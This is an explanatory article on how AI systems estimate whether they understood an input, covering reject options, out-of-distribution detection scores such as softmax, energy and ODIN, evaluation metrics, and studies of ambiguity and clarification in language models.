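# Input-awareness scores and out-of-distribution detection: how AI systems judge whether they understand an input

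## What an input-awareness gate is and the terms needed to judge one

An input-awareness gate is a part of an AI system that estimates how likely the system is to have understood each input correctly, then either lets the system act or sends the case elsewhere. Here, "understood" means only that the system arrived at the right transcript, label or reading of a request. Engineers add gates because a trained model ordinarily returns an answer to any input, including inputs its training did not prepare it for.

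Speech recognition gives an example. Whisper, OpenAI's family of speech-to-text models, does not list Irish among its languages. In *BlasBench*, Raj and Conway (2026) ran four versions of it on about 1,700 recordings of spoken Irish and often got back fluent English. In one recording, the speaker says, roughly, that a bomb exploded outside the governor general's office, but the transcript is "thank you for listening and have a good day". In another, the speaker says that a man was then moved to Addenbrooke's hospital in Cambridge, and the transcript has "edinburghs hospital in cambridge". This error is harder to catch because the transcript keeps the topic and one of the place names. Raj and Conway measured word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words actually spoken. Extra words can push the rate past 100%, as happened with all four versions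 on both test sets, and the worst reached 588%. A gate that refused every Irish recording would have beaten all four on this measure, because an empty transcript scores exactly 100%.

This can happen even when the system can process the language. *Knowing when you don't know*, a 2021 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, describes giving a French sentence to speech services from Google, Amazon and IBM that were set to English. Google's service returned "Recovering a pavoni to sell Breezy Novi Community, Catalyst of Celeste." The same services would have done well if set to French, and software that identifies languages is accurate and cheap, so they lacked only a check on the input's language. A reader objected that speech engines already attach a confidence figure to every word. The author replied that those figures had never been very good.

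There is some evidence on why a model's own confidence can mislead in such cases. In *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models*, Yanuka, Giryes and Alper (2026) tested two models that transcribe speech sounds on 43 languages absent from their training. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to identify which training language the model assigned each recording to, and how strongly. Teop, a language of Papua New Guinea, was assigned to Thai. For sounds that the assigned language lacks, the share the models got right was five to six percentage points lower in the third of recordings with the strongest assignments than in the third with the weakest. The effect is small, and accuracy did not fall for sounds common to both languages. Still, a gate that took a strong assignment as a sign of understanding would have ranked the recordings the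 wrong way round for the sounds that the assigned language lacks.

### The four steps of a gate

First an input arrives: a recording, a photograph, a message. Then some procedure computes a score for it, a single number that should be higher when the system is more likely to have understood. The gate compares this score with a threshold that someone fixed beforehand. At or above the threshold the system acts, and below it the gate diverts the case. With s(x) for the score of input x and τ for the threshold, the rule is

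act if s(x) ≥ τ; divert if s(x) < τ.

*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) states the same rule for detecting unfamiliar images. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) combines the four steps into one function, which returns the model's prediction if the gate accepts the case and ∅ otherwise.

Someone has to decide whether ∅ means sending the input to a human reviewer, asking the user a question or using a cautious default. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda on accidents in machine learning, points out that asking a person doesn't help when there is no time to wait, and that a machine that can move could sometimes get better evidence instead, for instance by going closer to the speaker. Even with a good score, a gate works poorly if its threshold is badly placed or nobody reads the cases it diverts.

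The scoring procedure can be separate from the model, depend on it, or be built into it. In what Hendrickx and colleagues call a separated design, the procedure filters inputs before they reach the model, as a language identifier would in front of an English recogniser. Engineers can add such a filter to any existing model, and it saves the computation of running the model on rejected inputs, but it has no access to the model's mistakes. A dependent design computes the score from the model's own output or internal activity. It can detect cases where the model scores two answers almost equally, though it is only as good as the confidence measure it uses. In an integrated design, the model learns "reject" as an additional output alongside its ordinary task. This can improve both rejection and performance on the task, but it requires building the model anew.

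"Input-awareness score" is a descriptive label, not a standard term, and the relevant research goes by several other names. Confidence estimation estimates how sure a model should be of an answer. Selective prediction lets a model abstain when its confidence is low, failure detection looks for wrong answers, and out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) separates these fields largely by whether they deal with familiar inputs that the model may get wrong or with unfamiliar inputs. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) adds anomaly detection, novelty detection, outlier detection and open-set recognition as closely related fields, whose differences researchers often overlook. Safety engineers use further terms. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*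 (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), a study of camera-based runway detection during landing, includes monitoring of the "operational design domain", meaning the conditions, such as weather and lighting, for which the designers built the system. A score designed for one of these purposes can work poorly for another.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

An input is unfamiliar only relative to a reference distribution, the source it is judged against, which is usually the source of the training data. An input from that source is in-distribution (ID), and an input from a different source is out-of-distribution (OOD). The same recording can therefore be ID for one model and OOD for another. Irish speech is OOD for Whisper, but Irish recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of sentences read aloud, are ID for the models that volunteers have fine-tuned on that collection. Those models'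 error rates rose by 33 to 43 percentage points when Raj and Conway tested them on a second set of Irish recordings, made under different conditions.

That rise illustrates covariate shift, a change in how the input looks or sounds that leaves the right answer the same. A camera system also faces it at night. Semantic shift is a change in what the input is about. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a bicycle appearing to a system that has no bicycle category. Irish is something like this for Whisper, since the right transcript is in a language the model never learned to write.

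If x is an input and y is its correct label, covariate shift means that p(x) differs between training and use while p(y|x) stays the same. *ImageNet-OOD* defines semantic shift as having no labels in common between the training set and the new data. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) defines it more loosely, as any change in p(y). Taken literally, that would include a clinic seeing the same diseases in new proportions every winter, which most detectors are not meant to flag.

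Researchers disagree on whether a gate should stop covariate-shifted inputs. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, counts them as in-distribution because the classifier ought to handle them. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, count ink-marked photographs of skin lesions as out-of-distribution because the marks degrade the classifier's performance. Whether an alarm on a covariate-shifted input counts as an error therefore depends on the convention used.

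Near-OOD inputs resemble the reference data and far-OOD inputs clearly do not, but papers use these terms differently too. Some base the distinction on how similar the new classes are to the old ones. *COOkeD* uses "near" for new classes in a familiar visual style and "far" for new classes in an unfamiliar one. Often "near" means hard to detect, on the assumption that inputs are harder to detect when they resemble the reference data more closely. Anthony and colleagues found that this assumption can fail. Many detectors detected red ink, which resembles the lesions, more easily than black ink.

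### What a score is made from

A classifier with K classes ends in K numbers called logits, one raw score z for each class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)).

With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top class gets a probability of 67%. Raising the 2 to 5 increases that to 98%. Because of the exponential, modest changes in a logit can produce near-certainty. The probabilities must also add up to 1 over the model's classes, so none is left for "something else". The layers before the logits hold representations, which are lists of numbers that encode the input at each stage. The probe in the speech experiment estimated the language from these. A score can use logits, representations or both.

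### Measuring a score on ten inputs

Suppose an English speech recogniser receives ten recordings, five in English (ID) and five in other languages (OOD), and a gate gives them the following invented scores.

| Recording | Score | Source | Threshold 0.45 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | ID | act | act |
| B | 0.93 | ID | act | act |
| C | 0.90 | OOD | act | act |
| D | 0.85 | ID | act | act |
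| E | 0.78 | ID | act | act |
| F | 0.66 | OOD | act | divert |
| G | 0.52 | OOD | act | divert |
| H | 0.45 | ID | act | divert |
| I | 0.30 | OOD | divert | divert |
| J | 0.12 | OOD | divert | divert |

The most common summary is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For each possible threshold, this curve shows the share of ID inputs that the gate accepts against the share of OOD inputs that it accepts. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark suite, interprets AUROC more simply as the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD one. The table holds 25 such pairs. A and B each outscore all five OOD recordings, D and E each outscore four, and H outscores two, so the ID recording scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs and the AUROC is 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

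AUROC averages over thresholds, but a working gate has only one. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a gate accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. With only five English recordings, reaching 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold must drop to 0.45. The gate then also accepts C, F and G, so FPR95 is 60%. A score can thus have a respectable AUROC even though a gate that uses it stops fewer than half of OOD inputs.

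Recall at a fixed false positive rate measures the same trade-off but treats OOD inputs as the positives. Recall is the share of OOD inputs that the gate diverts, and a false positive is an ID input that it diverts by mistake. If the operator tolerates a false positive rate of 20%, the gate may wrongly divert one English recording. A threshold of 0.70 wrongly diverts H and correctly diverts F, G, I and J, for a recall of 80%. In FPR95, by contrast, ID inputs are the positives, so a false positive is an OOD input that passed. FPR95 equals one minus the recall at a 5% false positive rate.

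The extra caution lowers coverage, the share of all inputs that the gate lets through, from 80% at the lower threshold to 50% at the higher one. The rarer unfamiliar inputs are, the larger the share of diverted inputs that are familiar. If only 10 recordings in 1,000 were foreign, the gate at 0.70 would, at the same rates, catch 8 of them and divert 198 of the 990 English ones. Only about 4% of the diverted recordings would then be foreign, although AUROC would still be 0.80.

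The same arithmetic works for errors. If the source column holds "transcribed correctly" and "transcribed wrongly", AUROC measures how well the score finds mistakes. All these figures depend only on the order of the scores, so halving every score and the threshold doesn't change them. Calibration is a separate property, the agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. If a score is calibrated, about 80% of the cases scored 0.8 turn out right.

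### From the reject option to the 2016 baseline

The idea of a machine that may decline to answer dates from the 1950s. Chow's *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957) considered machines that read printed characters blurred by poor printing and electrical noise. The design had one channel for each character, another for rejection, and a network that compared them. One criterion for the design was the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. Chow's later paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), derived a general relation between the two rates. Both papers assume that the probability distributions of the noise-damaged characters are known, so their analysis does not cover a character from an alphabet the machine was never given.

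*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) called for models that often perform well in unfamiliar conditions and that recognize when they are performing badly, so that they can act cautiously or ask a person for help. In one of its examples, a speech system trained on clean recordings does very poorly on noisy ones, yet is often highly confident in its errors. Some of its authors had seen this happen. The paper proposed, as a test project, building a speech system whose confidence would stay accurate on noisy and accented speech.

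In the same year, Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) provided a simple score, the largest softmax probability, and a standard way to test it. They tested it on telling a classifier's errors from its correct answers and on telling OOD inputs from ID ones. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection", and the current line of research starts from their paper.

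A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%, which is absurd as a statement of confidence. Yet real digits tended to score higher still, so the top probability separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90. For a classifier of small colour photographs, AUROC was 0.95 for detecting pictures of unrelated scenes and 0.93 for detecting the classifier's own mistakes. The method worked less well when the unfamiliar inputs were more like the familiar ones. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, AUROC was 0.80 for detecting words from tweets but 0.61 for words from weblogs, whose style is nearer to newspaper prose. The tagger's average top probability on the weblog words was 93%.

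Hendrycks and Gimpel presented the method as a baseline, and others soon improved on it. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced a detector called ODIN. In the paper's headline comparison, ODIN accepted 4.3% of OOD images, compared with 34.7% for the baseline, when the threshold was set to accept 95% of ID images.

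## What the score is meant to detect

Hendrycks and Gimpel used one score to detect both a classifier's mistakes and inputs from outside its training distribution. People who build gates often want it to detect other problems too. At least five things can go wrong between an input and an answer, and they call for different responses.

The input may be unfamiliar. For example, a fire-detection camera may film steam when its training images showed none. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) names fog and steam as typical causes of false alarms in such systems. The system has no sound basis for labelling the steam, so the gate should pass the case to a person or use a cautious default.

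A familiar kind of input may also be damaged, such as a photograph with a third of the scene covered, and the remedy is to get a better copy.

Other inputs are intact but ambiguous, and the system should ask the user to clarify them. For example, Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues note in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) that "Who won the race?" is a clear English sentence but leaves out which race.

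A model can also misread an input that is familiar, complete and clear. Li and colleagues trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. It mislabelled 23% of new test images, even though they came from the same source as the training images. Asking for clarification doesn't help with such a picture, but a second model or a person can check the label.

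Finally, the system may read the input correctly but answer it wrongly, as when a language model understands a sum but adds it up wrong. A calculator would fix this, but a clarifying question would annoy the user without helping.

A low score on its own doesn't tell an operator which of the five has happened.

### Familiar inputs and understood inputs

Much of the confusion comes from treating "familiar" and "understood" as the same property. An input can have either one without the other, as some invented cases for the fire camera show.

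| | Understood | Misunderstood |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Daytime smoke like that in the training images, labelled "smoke" | Thin smoke against cloud, common in the training images, labelled "cloud" |
| Unfamiliar | Smoke filmed by a new make of camera, labelled "smoke" | Steam from a cooling tower, absent from the training images, labelled "smoke" |

A gate that scores only familiarity acts on the top row and diverts the bottom row. This works for the daytime smoke and the steam. But the gate also acts on the thin smoke case, so the system misses a fire. It also diverts a correct alarm from the new camera.

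Better familiarity detection doesn't help with either error. A perfect detector would accept every CIFAR-100 test image, because all of them are in-distribution, and the classifier would mislabel 23% of them. The detector would also divert every image from the new camera, even if the classifier labeled them accurately.

### Pointwise competence

Rajendran and LeVine (2019), in *Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation*, define a target closer to what a gate needs. They call it competence, and it applies to one input at a time:

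competence at x = p( E(f(x), f̂(x)) < δ | x, f̂ ).

Here f̂ is the model, f(x) is the true answer, E is a measure of error and δ is a limit that the user chooses. Competence is the probability that the model's error on the input x is below δ. If E is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, any δ between 0 and 1 gives ordinary confidence, the probability that the answer is right. Other users may care only whether the true class is among the model's top few guesses, or how far off its probabilities are. The model counts as competent at x if the probability that its error is below δ exceeds a second number, ε, which serves as the gate's threshold.

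Nobody knows f(x) when the system is in use, so competence has to be estimated. Rajendran and LeVine's estimate, the ALICE score, has the form

p(D|x) × Σ_j 1[E(c_j, f̂(x)) < δ] × p(c_j | x, D).

D is the event that x is in-distribution. The sum adds the probabilities of the classes c_j that would keep the error below the limit if they were the true class. Suppose a bird classifier labels a photograph "sparrow". The photograph has a 0.9 chance of being in-distribution and, if it is, the probabilities are 0.5 for sparrow, 0.4 for finch and 0.1 for hawk. If the label must be the exact species, the score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If the true species only has to be among the top two, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A second photograph might get 0.95 for sparrow but have only a 0.1 chance of being in-distribution, so its score for the exact species would be 0.095.

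The formula assumes that the model has no competence outside the distribution. Rajendran and LeVine make this assumption because familiar data alone cannot show how the model will perform on unfamiliar data, and they would rather underrate a competent model than trust an incompetent one. The score can therefore flag the thin smoke that the fire camera misreads, but it still diverts the new camera's correct alarm.

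In one test, 10% of the images were from the classifier's own data and 90% were photographs of house numbers. ALICE ranked the familiar images above the others with a mean average precision of 0.87, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.46 for the top softmax probability. Without the factor p(D|x), its precision fell to 0.10, no better than chance. The benefit was much smaller for a well-trained network on familiar images, at 0.978 compared with 0.975.

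### Correct answers as a substitute for understanding

Competence concerns error, which researchers measure by comparing a system's answers with the right ones. Datasets usually include the right answers but seldom record how a system read the input, so researchers use correctness as a proxy for understanding. As a result, a system that misreads a question but guesses the right answer is counted as having understood it, and one that makes an arithmetic mistake after reading the question correctly is counted as having misunderstood.

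An answer can also be accurate but address a question the user didn't have in mind. Wen, Dong and colleagues studied this in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), using deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations. They collected queries that three junior researchers had put to such an agent and later reworded. The first versions often lacked a scope (such as a period or population), a technical term or a preference about the answer. The team then removed the same kinds of detail from benchmark questions and graded the resulting reports against the original questions.

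On one benchmark, removing all these details cut the score of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 0.61 to 0.22. But across the two benchmarks where citations could be checked, 71% of the documents it cited supported the attached claims when the questions were complete and 69% when they were vague, a difference that was not statistically significant.

One question was about nebulized tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the question left out the surgery, another agent wrote mostly about bleeding from the lungs, and the score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A gate that checked each claim against its source could have passed that report. But omissions do not always matter. When the researchers removed "moderate-to-severe" from a question about an eczema drug, the answer still covered the severe cases and kept its perfect score.

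### Uncertainty from the input and from limited learning

Researchers commonly distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input and the process that produced it, and a better model cannot remove it. Rajendran and LeVine give the example of a classifier that sorts things into red and blue and is given something purple. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited learning, so more data or a better model can reduce it.

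Vashurin and colleagues argue that this division hides something a gate needs to know. Uncertainty can be irreducible for the input as it stands and still vanish once the user adds a few words. They call this part specification uncertainty and separate it from the aleatoric uncertainty that would remain after clarification:

total = residual aleatoric + specification + epistemic.

Three cases show the difference. In each, two answers are equally likely, so the total uncertainty is one bit, the same as for a fair coin.

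- A user asks who won the race and could mean either of two races. The model has the right winner for both. A clarifying question removes the whole bit, so all of it is specification uncertainty.
- A user asks how a fair coin will land. No clarification and no training will help, so the uncertainty is residual aleatoric. The system can only decline to predict.
- A user names the race exactly, but two equally plausible versions of the model name different winners, each with certainty. The uncertainty is epistemic, and the remedy is a better model.

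In the general formula, z stands for a possible meaning of the input and θ for a possible version of the model:

H(q) = E[H(q_zθ)] + E[KL(q_zθ ‖ q_θ)] + E[KL(q_θ ‖ q)].

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, and KL measures how much one distribution differs from another. The first term is the uncertainty left when both the meaning and the model are fixed. The second measures how much the answers vary with the meaning, and the third measures how much they vary with the model.

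To estimate these terms, Vashurin and colleagues had a language model write five possible clarifications of each input, then ran several models on all of them. One test used AmbigQA, a set of factual questions, many of which have more than one valid reading. With versions of a small Google model, specification uncertainty separated ambiguous from unambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.51 for residual aleatoric uncertainty. Residual aleatoric uncertainty was better at detecting wrong answers to the unambiguous questions, with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with a near-chance 0.53 for specification uncertainty. A system that uses specification uncertainty to decide when to ask for clarification would therefore need another score to decide whether to trust its answer.

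The separation mattered less for damaged inputs. When the researchers deleted the key passage from a text, ordinary uncertainty, computed without any clarifications, detected the damage with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.78 for specification uncertainty. On ambiguous questions, the ordinary measure scored 0.50, no better than chance. Even an AUROC of 0.66 is a weak basis for a gate, since it would miss many ambiguous questions or interrupt many users whose questions were clear.

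### Ambiguous requests

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) suggests why greater capability alone won't remove the problem. People leave out what seems obvious to them, so a request can be unclear even when the assistant could carry out every reading of it.

Recognising ambiguity and acting on it are also separate abilities. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous. Most models correctly labelled 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but when simply asked to answer, they nearly always did. The highest rate of clarifying questions was about 5%. The models were already old by 2026 (GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 among them), and the recognition figures somewhat overstate their ability, because many models also called clear questions ambiguous. Even so, the gap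 between recognising ambiguity and asking about it is large. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages raised accuracy but made clarifying questions even rarer.

The newer agents in Wen and colleagues' study did a little better. On the vaguest queries, the GPT-5.4 agent asked for clarification in 13–18% of runs, depending on the benchmark, and showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing in 55–74%. In the rest, it stated an assumption and carried on. Across the three agents, runs with a stated assumption usually lost more quality than runs that showed no awareness of a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice mainly the worst gaps, where an assumption is least likely to be right.

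Whether a system should ask for clarification may also depend on what it can answer. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) use the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", which has two valid answers: Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. They call the set of valid answers world ambiguity, and the subset that a particular model can supply model ambiguity. Under their rule, the model abstains if it can supply no valid answer, answers if it can supply one, and asks if it can supply several.

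Their method for finding that subset, CircleClar, works in a loop. The model lists possible answers, writes a clarified question for each, and then answers those questions from scratch. The method keeps an answer if the model returns to it often enough. It was the best at recovering the right set in seven of the twelve combinations of four models and three datasets. Because it checks only for consistency, it cannot catch an error that the model repeats consistently.

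The rule is also open to question because a model that can supply only Johansson would answer without asking, and a user who meant the 1967 film would get a wrong answer and no warning. Tang and colleagues reply, in effect, that such a model has no alternative to act on. That is true, but a gate could still warn the user that the question has other readings.

### What the user agreed to

An agent that works for one person over months can misread that person even when every message is clear. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant that offers to decline cold sales pitches without checking with the user first. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it if the user accepted the offer, but ask if the user changed the subject.

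Chen and colleagues built 160 scenarios of this kind. They counted a pair of histories as a success only if the agent acted after acceptance and asked when there had been no acceptance. The best combination of model and memory system succeeded on 23% of pairs. An agent that chose at random between acting and asking would average 25%. All four models were small or fast versions, so larger ones may do better.

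More information didn't reliably help. Given the full conversation history, the models succeeded on 3–14% of pairs. Adding the text of the assistant's past proposals made one model act on ignored proposals in 53% of cases, up from 26%. Adding a note of whether the user had accepted helped more, raising success from 9% to 34% for one model and from 7% to 41% for another, though a third stayed near zero. The failures therefore come partly from what the memory keeps and partly from how the model uses it. A score computed from the new sales pitch alone could not detect either problem, because the pitch is an ordinary message and the model is misreading a conversation from weeks earlier.

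### Choosing what counts as familiar

For a classifier trained on ten classes of photograph, the reference distribution is fairly obvious. Miyai, Yang and colleagues argue in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) that models such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with text, changed the definition and problem settings of OOD detection.

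CLIP can sort images into whatever classes the user names, without further training. If the user names only "cat" and "dog", a photograph of a bicycle falls outside the task, although CLIP's training images from the web surely included many bicycles. A similar difficulty arises with language models. Their pretraining text covers much of the web, and developers seldom publish it in full, so an operator usually can't check whether a request resembles something in it. Even a match would be weak evidence that the model can answer well, since the web contains plenty of questions that models answer badly.

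Calling an input "unfamiliar" requires naming a reference, such as the list of classes, the fine-tuning data, or the cases on which the team measured the system's accuracy. If a hospital's appointment assistant receives a question about income tax, the question is familiar relative to the pretraining text but unfamiliar relative to the hospital's test cases. For a gate, the test cases are often the most useful reference, because an alarm then means that the team has no measured error rate for inputs like this one. However, if the set of test cases is narrow, the gate will divert many requests that the system would have handled well.

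### Judging errors and unfamiliar inputs together

In use, a gate meets familiar inputs that the model gets wrong and unfamiliar inputs in the same stream. Researchers have mostly tested the two separately. Li and colleagues test them together, with one score for each and a threshold for each:

accept if s_OOD(x) ≥ τ_OOD and s_ID(x) ≥ τ_ID.

The first score measures how familiar the input looks, and the second measures how likely the label is to be right. Accepting an image counts as correct only if the image is in-distribution and correctly labelled, so accepting an OOD image is an error whatever label it received.

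Separate tests can make the worse system look better. Li and colleagues trained one classifier normally and another with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. CutMix slightly improved accuracy and made handwritten digits easier to detect as unfamiliar, but it made the classifier's confidence less useful for detecting its own errors. The normally trained classifier did better on the joint test.

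Scores designed for OOD detection show a similar trade-off. Li and colleagues tested a classifier on ImageNet photographs mixed with unfamiliar ones and measured the error rate among the images it accepted, averaged over levels of coverage.

| Score | Near-OOD images | Far-OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability alone | 0.241 | 0.098 |
| Energy, a score that pools all the logits, alone | 0.356 | 0.214 |
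| Mahalanobis distance from the training data, alone | 0.252 | 0.099 |
| Top softmax probability and Mahalanobis distance together | 0.226 | 0.077 |

The distance score helped little on its own but more when paired with another score, mostly on far-OOD images. This comparison favours pairs, however, because it uses the best thresholds for the test data, so two scores can never look worse than one. Li and colleagues also ran a fairer check with a different OOD score, setting the thresholds on one kind of unfamiliar image and testing them on another. The pair reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, here out of 100) of 26.0, against 24.9 for the better single score. With the best thresholds for the test data, the pair would have reached 31.9. Adding a second score therefore raised the F1 score only slightly, and by much less than poorly placed thresholds lowered it.

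*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in models that recognise actions in video. On Kinetics-600, a large collection of clips, the top softmax probability separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.80 for energy. It also did better on two smaller datasets, and the two scores were about equal on a fourth. Part of the reason is that energy is high when two classes both have high logits, even though the choice between them is doubtful.

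Training can create the same conflict. In outlier exposure, developers train a model to give low confidence to unfamiliar examples. Liu and colleagues explain that this also narrows the range of the model's confidence on familiar inputs, which makes right and wrong predictions harder to tell apart.

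## Scores read from a model's outputs

Softmax probability and energy are simple functions of the logits, so engineers can add either score to a trained classifier without retraining it. The best-known output-based scores date from 2016 to 2022. They still make up most of those listed in *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), and researchers routinely compare newer methods with them.

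### Four scores from the same logits

Take a classifier with logits z_1 to z_K and softmax probabilities p(1) to p(K). Four common scores are:

- maximum softmax probability: max p(k)
- entropy: −Σ p(k) log p(k), where a high value is suspect
- maximum logit: max z_k
- energy score: log Σ exp(z_k), also called the log-sum-exp

The first, third and fourth should be higher for familiar inputs. (Strictly, energy is minus the log-sum-exp, and gates flip the sign.)

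Suppose a three-class model gives input A the logits (10, 6, 6) and input B the logits (4, 0, 0).

| Score | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| Entropy | 0.26 bits | 0.26 bits |
| Maximum logit | 10 | 4 |
| Energy score | 10.04 | 4.04 |

For A, the top probability is e^10 / (e^10 + 2e^6), which simplifies to 1 / (1 + 2e^−4), or 0.965. B simplifies to the same expression, because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits and the top logit leads by 4 in both cases. The energy score also depends on the logits' overall level. A gate with an energy threshold of 7 would therefore accept A and divert B, while no threshold on the softmax probability could separate them.

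The two scores are linked by an identity:

log max p(k) = max z_k − log Σ exp(z_k).

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, argue that both terms on the right tend to be larger for familiar inputs, so subtracting one from the other discards useful information. In one example, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset similar to CIFAR-100 but with ten classes, gave a familiar photograph a top probability of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99. The two images' energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

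They also claim that energy is theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs, since training tends to raise the energy score of training examples. This seems too strong. The usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, and adding 6 to every logit of an input leaves those unchanged, so the loss doesn't require familiar inputs to get higher logits overall. Networks often do give familiar inputs higher logits, but experiments are needed to find out how often.

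In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the energy score cut the share of OOD images accepted at the 95% setting from 51% to 33% for a CIFAR-10 classifier. AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on two of the six sets of unfamiliar images. For CIFAR-100, the share of OOD images accepted fell less, from 80% to 74%, according to *energy ood*, the code repository for their paper.

Entropy uses all the probabilities. If a classifier splits its probability equally between two classes, the entropy is 1 bit. If it gives one class 0.5 and spreads the other 0.5 evenly over 500 classes, the entropy is about 5.5 bits, although the top probability is the same. In practice this extra information has often made little difference. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried a measure that ranks inputs exactly as entropy does, and its results closely tracked those of the top probability. Entropy alone can also be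 a poor OOD score, according to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026). A familiar image that fits two classes equally well has high entropy too.

The maximum logit is meant for classifiers with many similar classes. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) point out that such a classifier may split its probability between similar classes even when the image is clearly familiar. With logits of (10, 10, 0), the top probability is only 0.50, so a softmax gate would rank this input below input B, while the maximum logit ranks it above.

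The maximum logit raised average AUROC from 0.76 to 0.86 on Places365, a collection of scene photographs in 365 categories. The gain on CIFAR-10, which has ten fairly distinct classes, was about a tenth of a percentage point. The Places365 average somewhat overstates the method's benefit because it includes computer-generated blobs, for which AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.98. AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64 on real photographs of scene types absent from training.

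### ODIN

ODIN, the 2017 detector that cut the baseline's error so sharply, keeps the softmax probability but changes how it is computed. It first divides every logit by a temperature T, often 1,000:

S(x; T) = max exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T).

At T = 1, the top probability depends mostly on how far the top logit exceeds the second-highest one. At a very high temperature, all the probabilities are nearly equal, and the top probability varies only slightly between inputs, depending on how far the top logit exceeds the average of the others.

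Suppose a photograph of a dog gets logits of 10 for dog, 7 for cat and 0 for both car and truck, while an unfamiliar image gets (10, 6, 5, 5). The unfamiliar image scores higher at T = 1 (0.969 to 0.952), but the dog scores higher at T = 1,000 (0.2514 to 0.2509). These scores are useless as probabilities, but a gate uses only their order. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* reports this pattern in real images, where a dog photograph's logit for dog is close to those for cats and far from those for vehicles, while an unfamiliar image's logits below the highest are close together.

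Temperature alone would not separate inputs A and B, whose gaps are identical. ODIN's other step changes the image itself, moving every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log S(x; T)).

Here ∇_x is the gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the score, and ε is the size of the change. The log score rises by roughly ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Familiar images tend to have larger gradients than unfamiliar ones with the same starting score, so the change raises their scores more. The engineer needs access to the network's weights to compute the gradient, and scoring each image takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

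ODIN's published results came from favourable conditions. For each set of unfamiliar images, the researchers chose T and ε using 1,000 images from that set, although they found the choice of tuning images mattered little. ODIN also improved on the baseline much less when the unfamiliar images were close to the training data. When the researchers trained a network on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and tested it on the other 20, ODIN accepted 81% of the unfamiliar images as familiar, compared with 84% for the baseline.

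### Rankings in later benchmarks

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared nearly 40 methods, tuning them on unfamiliar images whose classes did not appear in the test. The table gives AUROC for the scores above and for ASH, a 2022 method that prunes and rescales a network's representation before computing a score.

| Score | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD |
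|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.760 | 0.852 | 0.880 | 0.907 |
| ODIN | 0.748 | 0.895 | 0.829 | 0.880 |
| Energy | 0.759 | 0.895 | 0.876 | 0.912 |
| Maximum logit | 0.765 | 0.896 | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| ASH | 0.782 | 0.957 | 0.753 | 0.785 |

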